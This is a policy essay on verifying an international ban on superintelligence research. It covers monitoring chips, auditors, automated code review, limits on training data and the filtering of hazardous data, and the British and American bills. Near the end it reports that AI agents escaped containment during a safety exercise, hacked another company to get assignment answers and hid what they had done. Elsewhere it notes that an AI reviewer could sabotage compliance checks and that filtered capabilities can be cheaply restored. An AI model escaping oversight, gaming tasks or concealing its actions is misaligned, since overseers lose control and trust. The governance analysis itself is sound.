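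Whistleblowing intrudes little on privacy, because nobody has to search anyone. Keeping the forbidden method secret is harder, since a convincing report might have to describe it. The whistleblower also takes a personal risk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI parted with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The three dispute this and say their dismissal may have a chilling effect on other employees, according to Dent (2026), *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Whoever is right, an employee who finds evidence of banned research would need to know in advance that taking it to inspectors is legal.

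### Intelligence gathering

Intelligence agencies could begin by monitoring the people and organisations most able to break the ban, for example by intercepting messages, recruiting informants, or following payments for hired experts and rented chips. Finding a project that nobody suspects is harder, but some violators would reveal themselves by publishing their research. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks inspectors could do the same for AI.

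All of these methods exist today. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START authorise each side to monitor the other by satellite and similar means, and forbid interfering with this monitoring. Reading published papers invades nobody's privacy, but intercepting messages is much more intrusive and exposes the suspect's colleagues and relatives as well as the suspect.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows that satellites and electricity records can reveal large data centres but not small ones. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need a distinctive cooling plant. In one test, software that examines satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed every smaller one. A thousand H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. At about a kilowatt each, sixteen would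 draw roughly as much power as two home car chargers.

Agencies also cannot simply count the chips. Researchers have used public sources to identify which companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of sixteen chips each.

Monitors cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would finish a banned training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. A covert state project might therefore evade the compute cap long before algorithmic progress makes the cap ineffective.

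Finding sixteen H100s would not prove a violation, because the draft treaty allows them. Agencies would need evidence of what the owner was doing with the chips, which would have to come from informants, messages or a search of the owner's files. They would first need a reason to suspect the owner.

### Auditors inside companies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full-time at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher would place treaty auditors in high-risk AI companies in the same way. Working on site, auditors could ask researchers what they are working on and compare the answers with internal documents and the company's chip use.

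AI companies began giving outsiders access in 2026, though to assess safety and not to enforce a ban. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". The six METR staff use company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but it cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Access expanded quickly. For an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked only from a company document, and Anthropic could have blocked publication.

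OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September, but the company's pilot programme in November offered less. The programme's terms vary by assessor. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access that is explicitly not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused.

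Apollo Research, another assessor, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If they hear from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal chat, says Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

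These terms may be tolerable for a voluntary safety assessment, but a treaty auditor could not accept them. A company hiding banned research would steer the auditor away from the people who knew about it. The auditor would need to choose whom to interview and what to read, and the company should have no power to end the arrangement.

Trade secrets are a harder problem. Anthropic told METR it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Proof that a company had broken a research ban would often be the same kind of information, such as a better way to train models. An auditor who reported it to other governments would spread the discovery that the treaty was meant to contain.

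Auditors can find violations only at organisations that have declared themselves, or at other sites that staff tell them about. They can notice a small experiment as easily as a large one if it happens in the building they are auditing and colleagues talk about it. Without such a tip, they would not learn about an experiment run on sixteen chips in another town.

### Reviewing code, plans and papers

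Automated code review, which Scher ranks above human auditors, would reduce the risk to trade secrets. An AI system would read all the code at a high-risk company, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents too. It would report only what mattered for compliance, such as a new training algorithm in a program. Human inspectors would look further only when necessary.

Programmers already use AI tools that search code for bugs, and developers could adapt some of them to look for banned research. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the AI reviewer saw every program, that employees could not trick it, and that it was not sabotaging the check. An AI system good enough to recognise an important new algorithm might also be good enough to invent one, so the reviewer would need guarding. False alarms seem manageable. If a company made 10,000 code changes a day and the reviewer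 wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have ten false alarms a day to examine.

Companies could also keep a tamper-proof record of their code. Each company would file a daily *cryptographic fingerprint*, a short string computed from all its files. The string reveals nothing about the code, but any change to the files would produce a different string. If inspectors later suspected a violation, they could demand the old files and check whether anyone had altered them.

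A cheaper measure would be to require at least five employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that no banned research was under way. American law already makes chief executives certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher doubts that signatures would stop a highly competent violator.

Researchers whose legal work comes close to the banned area could have to register their plans before starting, much as ethics boards already review experiments on people. Scher thinks registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, because a reviewer may notice that a project is approaching banned research before its author does. It would also remove an excuse, since doing unregistered work would itself break a clear rule. But reviewers would have to predict what an idea might lead to, and they would probably have predicted wrongly for the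 transformer.

Review before publication comes later, when the result exists but few people have seen it. AI researchers write far more papers than the NSA ever reviewed under its voluntary scheme, so Scher suggests that software do the first sorting. Many researchers also develop their code in public and would have to stop doing so.

Unlike most of these measures, neither review depends on how much compute a project uses. Their weakness is that they rely on researchers to submit their work. They would also gather the field's unpublished ideas in one office, making it an attractive target for spies.

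### Inspecting declared training runs

As long as powerful AI needs large clusters and inspectors monitor nearly all of them, anyone who secretly discovers a better algorithm will almost certainly have to run it on a monitored cluster eventually.

Scher would have operators of monitored clusters submit the code for all training runs, or for those above a certain size. Automated reviewers would compare each method with what was known when the ban began and check whether anything new mattered for frontier AI. If it did, inspectors would investigate. Honest operators would also have to expose their code, though more to software than to people.

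This check can reveal research by companies, states or academics that nobody noticed at the time. It is not ready to use, because inspectors also need proof that the submitted code is what the chips ran, and methods for proving that need more research.

This check on monitored clusters also fails at about the same time as the compute cap. Once sixteen unmonitored H100s are enough to train the forbidden system, its builder doesn't need to use the new method on a monitored cluster. Until then, the check removes much of the benefit of secret research.

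Other checks on declared chips have similar limits. Software could screen the requests people send to AI models, or guess what a chip is doing from its power consumption and memory traffic, much as cloud companies look for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Both methods work only on chips that inspectors have found. Running an AI model takes relatively few chips, so a small number of unmonitored ones could still be used for a lot of forbidden research.

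### One discovery, from idea to use

Suppose an engineer works for a company that legally sells access to existing models. While trying to cut the electricity bill, she thinks of a training method that would need only a tenth of the usual compute.

Nobody can observe the idea, but if the engineer registers a plan to study it, a reviewer may recognise what it is and stop her. If she is honest, she might also recognise it herself and report it through the channel that Article IX of the draft requires. If she goes ahead, the code reviewer may flag her program, and her first experiment will appear in the records of the company's chips. Barnett's figures suggest an even chance that eight H100s are enough for the experiment. Colleagues will probably hear about the result, and one of them may report it or mention it to an auditor. If she writes a paper, another reviewer will read it. When the company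 uses the method in a large training run, inspectors will compare the code with the list of approved techniques.

There are six opportunities to expose the discovery: her plan, her code, the experiment, her colleagues, the paper and the large run. If each has an independent one-in-four chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75^6, or 82 per cent.

If she instead works in a university laboratory with sixteen unmonitored H100s and has registered nothing, her work can be detected only through her colleagues, the paper or the large run. The probability of detection falls to 58 per cent. If the finished system also fits on those sixteen chips, there is no large run to inspect, and the probability falls to 44 per cent.

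The one-in-four figure is invented, and real checks are not independent, because an engineer who alarms one reviewer will probably alarm the next. But the calculation shows where the losses come from. Most of the opportunities depend on the company declaring itself, and the two that don't depend on hardware require the researcher to tell somebody.

### Why research checks and chip checks need each other

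Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. A covert project could use them to test ideas and to run AI agents that do the research. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding such projects, and automated methods to be the best for monitoring declared companies. Governments could soon start using whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work, while many checks on chips still need years of engineering or at least substantial research. He is unsure how easy verification would be overall.

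Most other work on verification starts from the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks for rules on large-scale AI development, so that one layer can cover another's weak points. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many ideal technical checks did not exist yet, but that inspectors with physical access to a data centre could often manage without them. This only helps at sites that inspectors know about.

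Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling AI chips and agree with Scher that the weakest point is finding hidden chips. They expect this task to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls, while governments can still track new chips from the factory and control those already under supervision. Only two of the eight proposals would track where researchers work, and Scher co-wrote both.

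The treaty's drafters argue that a compute cap cannot last without a research ban. The ban also depends on the cap, because Scher's checks on declared chips assume that inspectors have already located the vast majority of AI chips. If the ban works from the start, checks on research and checks on chips will each keep the other effective for longer. If it starts after powerful AI already needs only a few chips, inspectors will have little to rely on except informants, intercepted messages and whatever researchers choose to disclose.

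## Restricting training data

Besides chips and algorithms, anyone building a forbidden system needs data. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so developers with small budgets will catch up, and regulators may have to turn to data and algorithms instead. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) considers data a more durable basis for regulation than model size. Data also accounted for most of the progress in Patel and Han's small-scale experiments.

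Data is also very hard to keep from people. As *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* points out, any number of developers can use the same dataset at once, datasets are easy to copy, owners often cannot stop others from using them, and developers can increasingly generate synthetic data.

### What each kind of data adds

General text teaches a model language, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Good text is much scarcer than text in general. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), one standard quality filter keeps about 2 per cent of a web crawl. But anyone who has the crawl and the filter can select the same text.

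Curated examples, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, teach particular skills more efficiently. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), models with 150 million parameters received the same amount of such material at different points in training, and those that received it later did worse on school mathematics problems. A developer who obtains good examples only at the end of training therefore benefits less from them, at least in models that small.

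Reinforcement learning requires practice environments. An environment is a task and software that scores attempts at it, such as a broken program and tests that a repaired version should pass. Good environments take skill to build, and their makers can keep them private.

The last kind of data is the output of stronger models. A developer collects a "teacher" model's answers and trains a "student" model to imitate them. Nvidia's report on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes this practice. The model's developers went over the smaller datasets many times and had to remove teacher answers that contained nationalistic phrases such as "our nation" or "our party".

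The blogger guywj observes in *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint* that the datasets easiest to own are often the least universally useful, and that their owners lose leverage once a model has trained on them. That leaves three things a government might plausibly control: unpublished practice environments, new scientific measurements, and access to the strongest models for training other models.

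### Capping code at 5 per cent

To stop new models from automating AI research, Scher suggests that a treaty might limit computer code to 5 per cent of the tokens in a legal training run. The finished model would also have to score below some threshold on tests of AI research skill. Inspectors would establish which data went into a run, then separate the code from the rest.

Five per cent is low by current standards. *The Magic Correlations* (2026), a study of how the training mixture affects later performance, compared code shares of 25, 35 and 45 per cent. An experiment in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) offers weak evidence that so small a share would make a model worse at code. An automatic scheduler cut the source best matched to coding to under 5 per cent of the mix, and the model ended up worse at code than models trained on fixed mixtures.

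But a small share of a large run is still a lot of code. The largest run the MIRI draft would permit is roughly a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, and a 5 per cent cap would allow 85 billion tokens of code in it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that included about 40 million tokens of the programming language Lisp, a quarter of one per cent of the total. These models were clearly better at predicting Lisp than models trained without it. Predicting Lisp is very different from doing AI research, so this doesn't show that the cap would fail. Scher offers the 5 per cent figure as an example and does not test it.

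The cap would affect more than programming. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that a higher share of code in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) generally improved performance on most tasks, especially mathematics. This broader effect of the cap is partly an advantage for a ban on superintelligence, but it would also hurt makers of harmless products. In *The Magic Correlations*, however, models trained on more code did worse on questions about the physical world and better on some about social situations, although the comparison covered only three mixtures, which is weak evidence for a trend.

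Developers would have an incentive to argue about what counts as code. In the same study of code-induced reasoning, researchers replaced runnable programs with looser versions, down to procedures written in ordinary language, and some of these also helped models to reason. A developer could presumably fill the other 95 per cent with such descriptions.

A violator could also start from a legal model and train it on the missing code. Doubling its 85 billion tokens of code would take sixteen H100s about 37 days at full speed, if the model fitted in their memory. That run would need approval under the draft because of its size, but it would be only about a twentieth the size of the original training run. The violator might not need to do this at all, because models downloaded before the treaty were trained without the cap. The rule would mainly keep legal developers from supplying a better model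 than those.

The test of research skill is meant to catch what the cap misses, but Scher concedes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

### Synthetic data and practice environments

A treaty could limit how much AI-written text a developer trains on, which models may write it, or what subjects it covers. Scher suggests that inspectors could run AI-text detectors over the training data. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* proposes measures for data vendors, including identity checks on their customers. It also proposes "canary tokens", unique strings planted in a dataset so that inspectors can tell a model was trained on it if the model reproduces them.

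These rules would work on companies that submit to inspection, but a covert project could generate its own training text with any capable model whose weights are public. Sixteen H100s could produce 20,000 tokens a second, or 1.7 billion a day, by the rough calculation given earlier. Training a model with 10 billion parameters using 10^22 FLOP takes about 170 billion tokens, which the same chips could generate in a little over three months.

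A model that copies a teacher's answers can approach the teacher's ability but has no obvious way to go far beyond it. Superintelligence would have to surpass every available teacher. Reinforcement learning offers a way to do that because it scores answers on whether they work rather than on whether they resemble someone else's. The practice environments it uses are therefore probably the data that matters most to a ban.

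Scher would have companies secure their existing environments and algorithms. He expects this to delay covert projects at first but to give no lasting assurance that they have not advanced. The delay might be short in mathematics and programming, since existing models can write new problems and software can check proofs and run tests. It might be longer in fields where checking an answer requires a laboratory experiment.

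### Controls on biological data

The most developed proposals for controlling data concern pathogens. At a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to keep AI from being used for bioweapons. The appeal included a call for controlled access to data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article in *Science*, proposes restrictions on a narrow set of pathogen data.

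*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) sorts biological data into five levels. The vast majority falls in level 0 and stays open. Level 1 covers the genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 4 covers measurements showing which changes make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity. For the most sensitive data, scientists would send their programs to a secure computing centre and receive only checked results, so the data would never leave the centre. Health researchers in England already work with patient records this way.

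The scheme applies to newly created data because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, nobody can recall data that has reached the open web. In a memo on US federal data, EBRC (2026) adds that individually harmless records may reveal a pathogen's characteristics when combined. Another commentator asks, in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), how the levels would have worked in that outbreak's first weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will spread, without the measurements in the higher levels. If that approach keeps improving, they would have to redraw the scheme.

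### Does withholding data withhold a skill?

In *Deep Ignorance*, the leading experiment on filtering training data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models with no useful knowledge of biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, software removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology, which eliminated between 8 and 10 per cent of the documents. A less strict version of the filter passed some of the suspect documents to a second program that assessed their meaning.

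The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance at choosing correct answers to questions about hazardous biology when they had to rate each answer separately. They did somewhat better when they were given all four options together, possibly by using clues in the wording. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

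O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards, which developers add to a finished model, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text. But when the prompt included a summary of a paper containing the answer, they answered about as well as the unfiltered model. A model with a search tool could find such papers itself, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns.

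Work from 2026 suggests that filtering training data is more effective on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material word by word instead of discarding whole documents. One reason to filter this finely is that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from stray phrases in English pages. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute about 30-fold. Roland and colleagues also found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models, up to 5 billion parameters, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp.

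Anyone who has relevant text can restore the missing knowledge with little extra training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text and then fine-tuned the resulting models on medical papers. A model with about a billion parameters predicted such papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning. That is roughly the length of a novel, and about 1/200,000 of the model's original training data. Regularly adjusting the model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting medical text raised the figure 20-fold, to 2.1 million tokens, but that is still only about 20 novels' worth of text.

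Protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from words, show the same pattern. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues withheld all viral proteins from models of up to 3 billion parameters. The largest models lost the most skill with viruses and almost none elsewhere. Restoring the lost skill cost at most about $80 of computing, or around an hour on sixteen H100s. They estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost under $100, assuming the attacker has suitable text. Sometimes filtering does not remove the skill in the first place. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), testers who gave the protein model ESM3 fragments of known hazardous proteins often got it to reconstruct the rest, although its developers had left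 related sequences out of its training.

So a filtered model's protection depends on the removed text being scarce, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. They note that the hazardous-biology dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that a truly dangerous collection would be harder to assemble. Code and papers on machine learning, by contrast, are among the easiest things on the internet to find. Someone who wanted to turn a model whose training data was 5 per cent code into an AI researcher could download the missing material in an afternoon, or paste the relevant papers into the prompt.

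The cap may work better than these experiments suggest, because they mostly measured knowledge, and programming is a skill that may take far more practice to restore than a set of facts. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning on a subject may teach it less well than pretraining does. Nobody seems to have trained a large model on very little code and then measured how much further training it needed to program well. That experiment would be more useful to a treaty's drafters than any of the existing ones.

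### Proving what a model was trained on

Enforcing a limit on training data requires a way to check what data developers used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as a procedure that lets a developer show an inspector which data produced a given model. The procedure should nearly always pass honest developers and fail those who lie about their data.

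The developer hands over the data in the order the model saw it, the training program, and copies of the model saved along the way, called checkpoints. An inspector could repeat the whole run, but that would cost as much as the original. Choi and colleagues instead use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they calculate

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*.

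If the model trained on *d* between two checkpoints, *M* should jump between them. An inspector can test a small sample of examples this way and repeat the training only for stretches that look suspicious. The developer must also commit in advance to a random starting point and data order. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could choose a starting point and order that make a false training record end at the right model.

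The checks added as little as 1.3 per cent to the cost of training, and they caught every attack published at the time. Choi and colleagues do not claim that the checks are provably secure, and expect them to miss a lie about only a few examples. Showing that a developer used no undeclared data is harder. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a company that trains on a private dataset first and on the declared one afterwards. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if someone can forge a second valid record for the same model, the model appears both to have trained on certain examples and not to have trained on them.

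*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses undeclared data more directly. At every training step, its software adds a compact fingerprint of the model and the data to a signed chain of records. It also replays a random selection of steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. If it replays 1 per cent of steps, it has a 99 per cent chance of catching a developer who falsifies 500 of them, but only a 10 per cent chance of catching one who falsifies ten. In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19 per cent longer. Earlier methods using full cryptographic proofs needed up to a second per step for a model 200 times smaller.

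Coarse checks suit a cap on code better than a ban on hazardous text. To use twice the permitted code, a developer would have to hide about one in twenty of its training tokens, which coarse checks should detect. But they could miss the 100,000 tokens that restored medical knowledge in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, which might take up only a single training step.

Neither method is ready for a treaty. Scher thinks Choi and colleagues' approach needs further research. Liu and Sharma's practical version assumes that the developer cannot break disguised software running on its own machines, which is a strong assumption if the developer is a government. Their largest model was also a fiftieth the size of one that the MIRI draft would allow. Even a perfect proof would only identify the data, so someone would still have to decide whether a file counted as code or whether an AI system had written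 it. The operators of a hidden cluster would submit no records.

### Particular skills or general ability

Limits on training data could restrict particular skills, at least where the necessary data is scarce and still unpublished, so the case for controlling new measurements of dangerous viruses is fairly strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering works better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. A British bill on superintelligence includes a duty to filter training data, which could make legal models less useful to terrorists.

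Filtering training data would do much less against superintelligence. For the purposes of the researchers who ran these experiments, it was a success that the models kept their general ability. But a ban on superintelligence has to limit general ability, which also allowed the filtered models to relearn medicine or virology so quickly. To limit it, a government would have to withhold ordinary text, which is already on countless hard drives. A thorough campaign to remove good copies of that text might make training harder for beginners, but it would not hinder a state or an established company.

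Better algorithms would weaken even that if they came closer to learning from as little data as people do. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for twenty years would take in about 220 million words, several thousand times less than the 1.7 trillion tokens in the example above. This comparison slightly overstates how efficiently people learn, because they also learn by seeing and doing, and evolution has shaped their brains in advance. Still, at six characters a word, those words would fill 1.3 gigabytes, less than a feature film takes up on a phone.

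## Two bills that would ban superintelligence by what it can do

Limits on chips, research and data restrict what goes into an AI system. A capability-based ban covers any system that can do certain things, so it still applies when the system becomes cheaper to build. In September 2026 lawmakers in Britain and the United States each proposed such a ban. The two bills define superintelligence differently, and neither uses the usual definition.

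### The British bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the British bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The introduced bill's definition, as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, differs only in changing one plural to a singular.

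This definition doesn't require a system to be generally intelligent. It also doesn't require the system to act on its own, whereas ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier proposal of Sobel's, covered only systems that could compromise national security autonomously. A hacking tool that criminals fully control could therefore qualify under this definition if it were powerful enough. The definition also depends on how strong the authorities are, so better police defences could make a banned system legal.

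The draft also names four "precursor skills", abilities whose growth suggests that a system is approaching superintelligence:

- breaking into computer systems;
- persuading or deceiving people into doing serious harm;
- getting enough money or credit to buy infrastructure, services or staff;
- designing, making or buying dangerous technology, such as biological weapons.

A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. A person who only supplies resources or carries out the system's instructions does not count as directing it. The Home Secretary could add skills with Parliament's approval.

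A "precursor accelerant" is a research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft specifies one, automated AI research. This is research in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work and influence its aims or methods without a person approving these before each major stage.

Anyone who intentionally tries to develop superintelligence, or to help others develop it, would commit a crime. Helping would include automating AI research and deliberately making a material improvement in a precursor skill. It would be no defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or that the company followed a voluntary safety code.

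The draft also covers recklessness, which matters because companies that train general-purpose models often get hacking ability as a by-product. A developer is reckless if there was a substantial risk of contributing to superintelligence and a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. If the work materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume the risk was substantial.

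Developers would also have to take precautions set by the Home Secretary. They would filter their training data, avoid rewarding precursor skills during training, and watch for related abilities that might carry over. A developer that skipped a relevant precaution would be presumed reckless unless it produced evidence to the contrary. Filtering could remove examples of malicious code, but it is unclear what a developer would remove to make a model less persuasive.

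The draft would require the main suppliers of AI computing power to keep a register of who uses it, how much they use and, where known, for what purpose. The draft does not cap compute.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September, before releasing its text. According to their summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would cover systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

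The text they unveiled on 23 September narrows the first test so that matching human ability is no longer enough. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) also reports that a system must exceed human ability. The second test covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

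The American bill would combine this permanent ban with a temporary compute limit. It would immediately halt work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set clear rules. Companies building such systems would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

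Roll Call adds that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch for. This difference matters because plenty of existing software can change how it works.

### Penalties, and powers to act before harm

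Under the British draft, a person who developed or operated superintelligence, or automated AI research, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court could add up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. It would also have to confiscate the model, code and hardware involved and order their destruction, apart from anything needed as evidence.

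The American bill provides for up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors' summary also includes a "corporate death penalty", which would dissolve a company that breaks the ban.

These penalties apply after a violation, and whether they would deter anyone is a separate question. The British draft also gives the Home Secretary two ways to intervene earlier.

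A *suspension notice* orders someone to stop a particular activity or stop using particular equipment. To issue one, the Home Secretary must reasonably believe that the person has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The draft doesn't limit how long a notice can last.

An *emergency direction* can impose similar restrictions on a company that has done nothing wrong. The only conditions are that the direction is necessary and that a precursor skill in one of the company's models has reached or is approaching a level that threatens national security. A direction could be used, for example, if a model unexpectedly became good at hacking halfway through training. It lasts at most six months, and the Home Secretary must give Parliament reasons for renewing it. A minister could still shut down a lawful business based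 on a disputed reading of the evidence, but the draft requires them to consider milder measures first. Anyone who ignored a notice or direction could go to prison for two years.

Inspectors could also test a model on business premises and forbid the company from watching or recording the test, which would make it harder for the company to train its next model to pass.

The American department would monitor leading systems throughout their development and use. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

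### Where the bills stand

Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government argue briefly for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support, which the government refused to give. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government does not consider the bill the "right approach" but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. A month later, the government was still struggling to agree on how far any rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

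On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading, normally its first full debate, was due on 13 November. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a forthcoming debate as the first of its kind, so MPs had probably not debated Sobel's bill.

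The American bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. It faces a Republican-controlled Congress, and in the week of the unveiling President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach.

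### Applying the definitions to a leading model

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced his bill, and the company's president said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. If Astra did qualify, the "match or exceed" definition would have covered it, and the ban would have applied to a product already on sale.

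The later wording leaves more room for argument. The sponsors' summary doesn't specify whether a system is to be compared with an average person or an expert, or how to count tasks. Astra probably beats an average adult on most written tests, but Epoch AI's November trial of leading models showed that the comparison with specialists is less clear. A prosecutor could list a thousand kinds of exam question, and the company could respond with a thousand jobs that take months of judgement.

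Under the British definition, Astra would be superintelligent if it could overcome the state. In July 2026 more than a thousand agents running on OpenAI's models escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The agents clearly had the first precursor skill, but evading a company's supervisors is much easier than making the army or the police ineffective, so a court would probably find that such a model was not yet superintelligent.

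Its successors would have more difficulty complying with the British bill. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement by Britain's AI minister the day before Sobel introduced his bill, cites tests by the government's AI Security Institute. In those tests, the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, a model released a year later could complete tasks about five times as long. This would almost certainly count as a material improvement, so the presumption of substantial risk would apply to nearly every new leading model. A company could try to improve its models at everything except hacking, but it would have to do so without making them much better at programming. The bill might therefore stop the development of leading models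 in Britain without limiting compute.

### What a compute cap would miss

Suppose that algorithms improve so much that someone can train a superintelligence with just under 10^22 FLOP, too little to need permission under the MIRI draft. The American pause would not apply either, because its threshold is a thousand times higher. Sixteen H100s would need about twenty years to reach that threshold, which is also above Scher and colleagues' estimates of the training compute for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. Both bills' definitions of superintelligence would still cover the new system, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

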